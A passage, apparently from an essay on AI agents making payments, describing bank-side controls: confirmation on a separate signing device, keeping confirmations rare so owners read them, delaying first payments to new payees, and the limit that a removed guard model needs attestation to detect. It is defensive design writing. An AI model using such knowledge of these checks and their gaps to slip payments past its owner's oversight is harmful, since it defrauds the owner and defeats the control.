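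For other payments, the bank can ask the owner to confirm. The owner should confirm on a separate device that displays the payee and amount and signs exactly those details. A card reader that does this has its own secret key, so it is a root of trust in a limited sense. But it only has to protect that key and display a payment correctly, and the bank doesn't have to verify anything about the phone.

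Confirmation works best when it is rare. If the assistant makes ten payments a month and nine go to approved companies that need no confirmation, the owner confirms only one and may read it carefully. An owner who has to confirm all ten may start approving them by habit, including a fraudulent one. The bank can also hold the first payment to a new payee for a day, which gives the owner time to notice a mistake and the bank time to learn of a revoked key.

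These measures limit only actions that pass through someone else's server, so they don't control what the model tells its owner. Detecting remotely that the owner has removed the guard model would still require an attestation that covers both the model and the guard.
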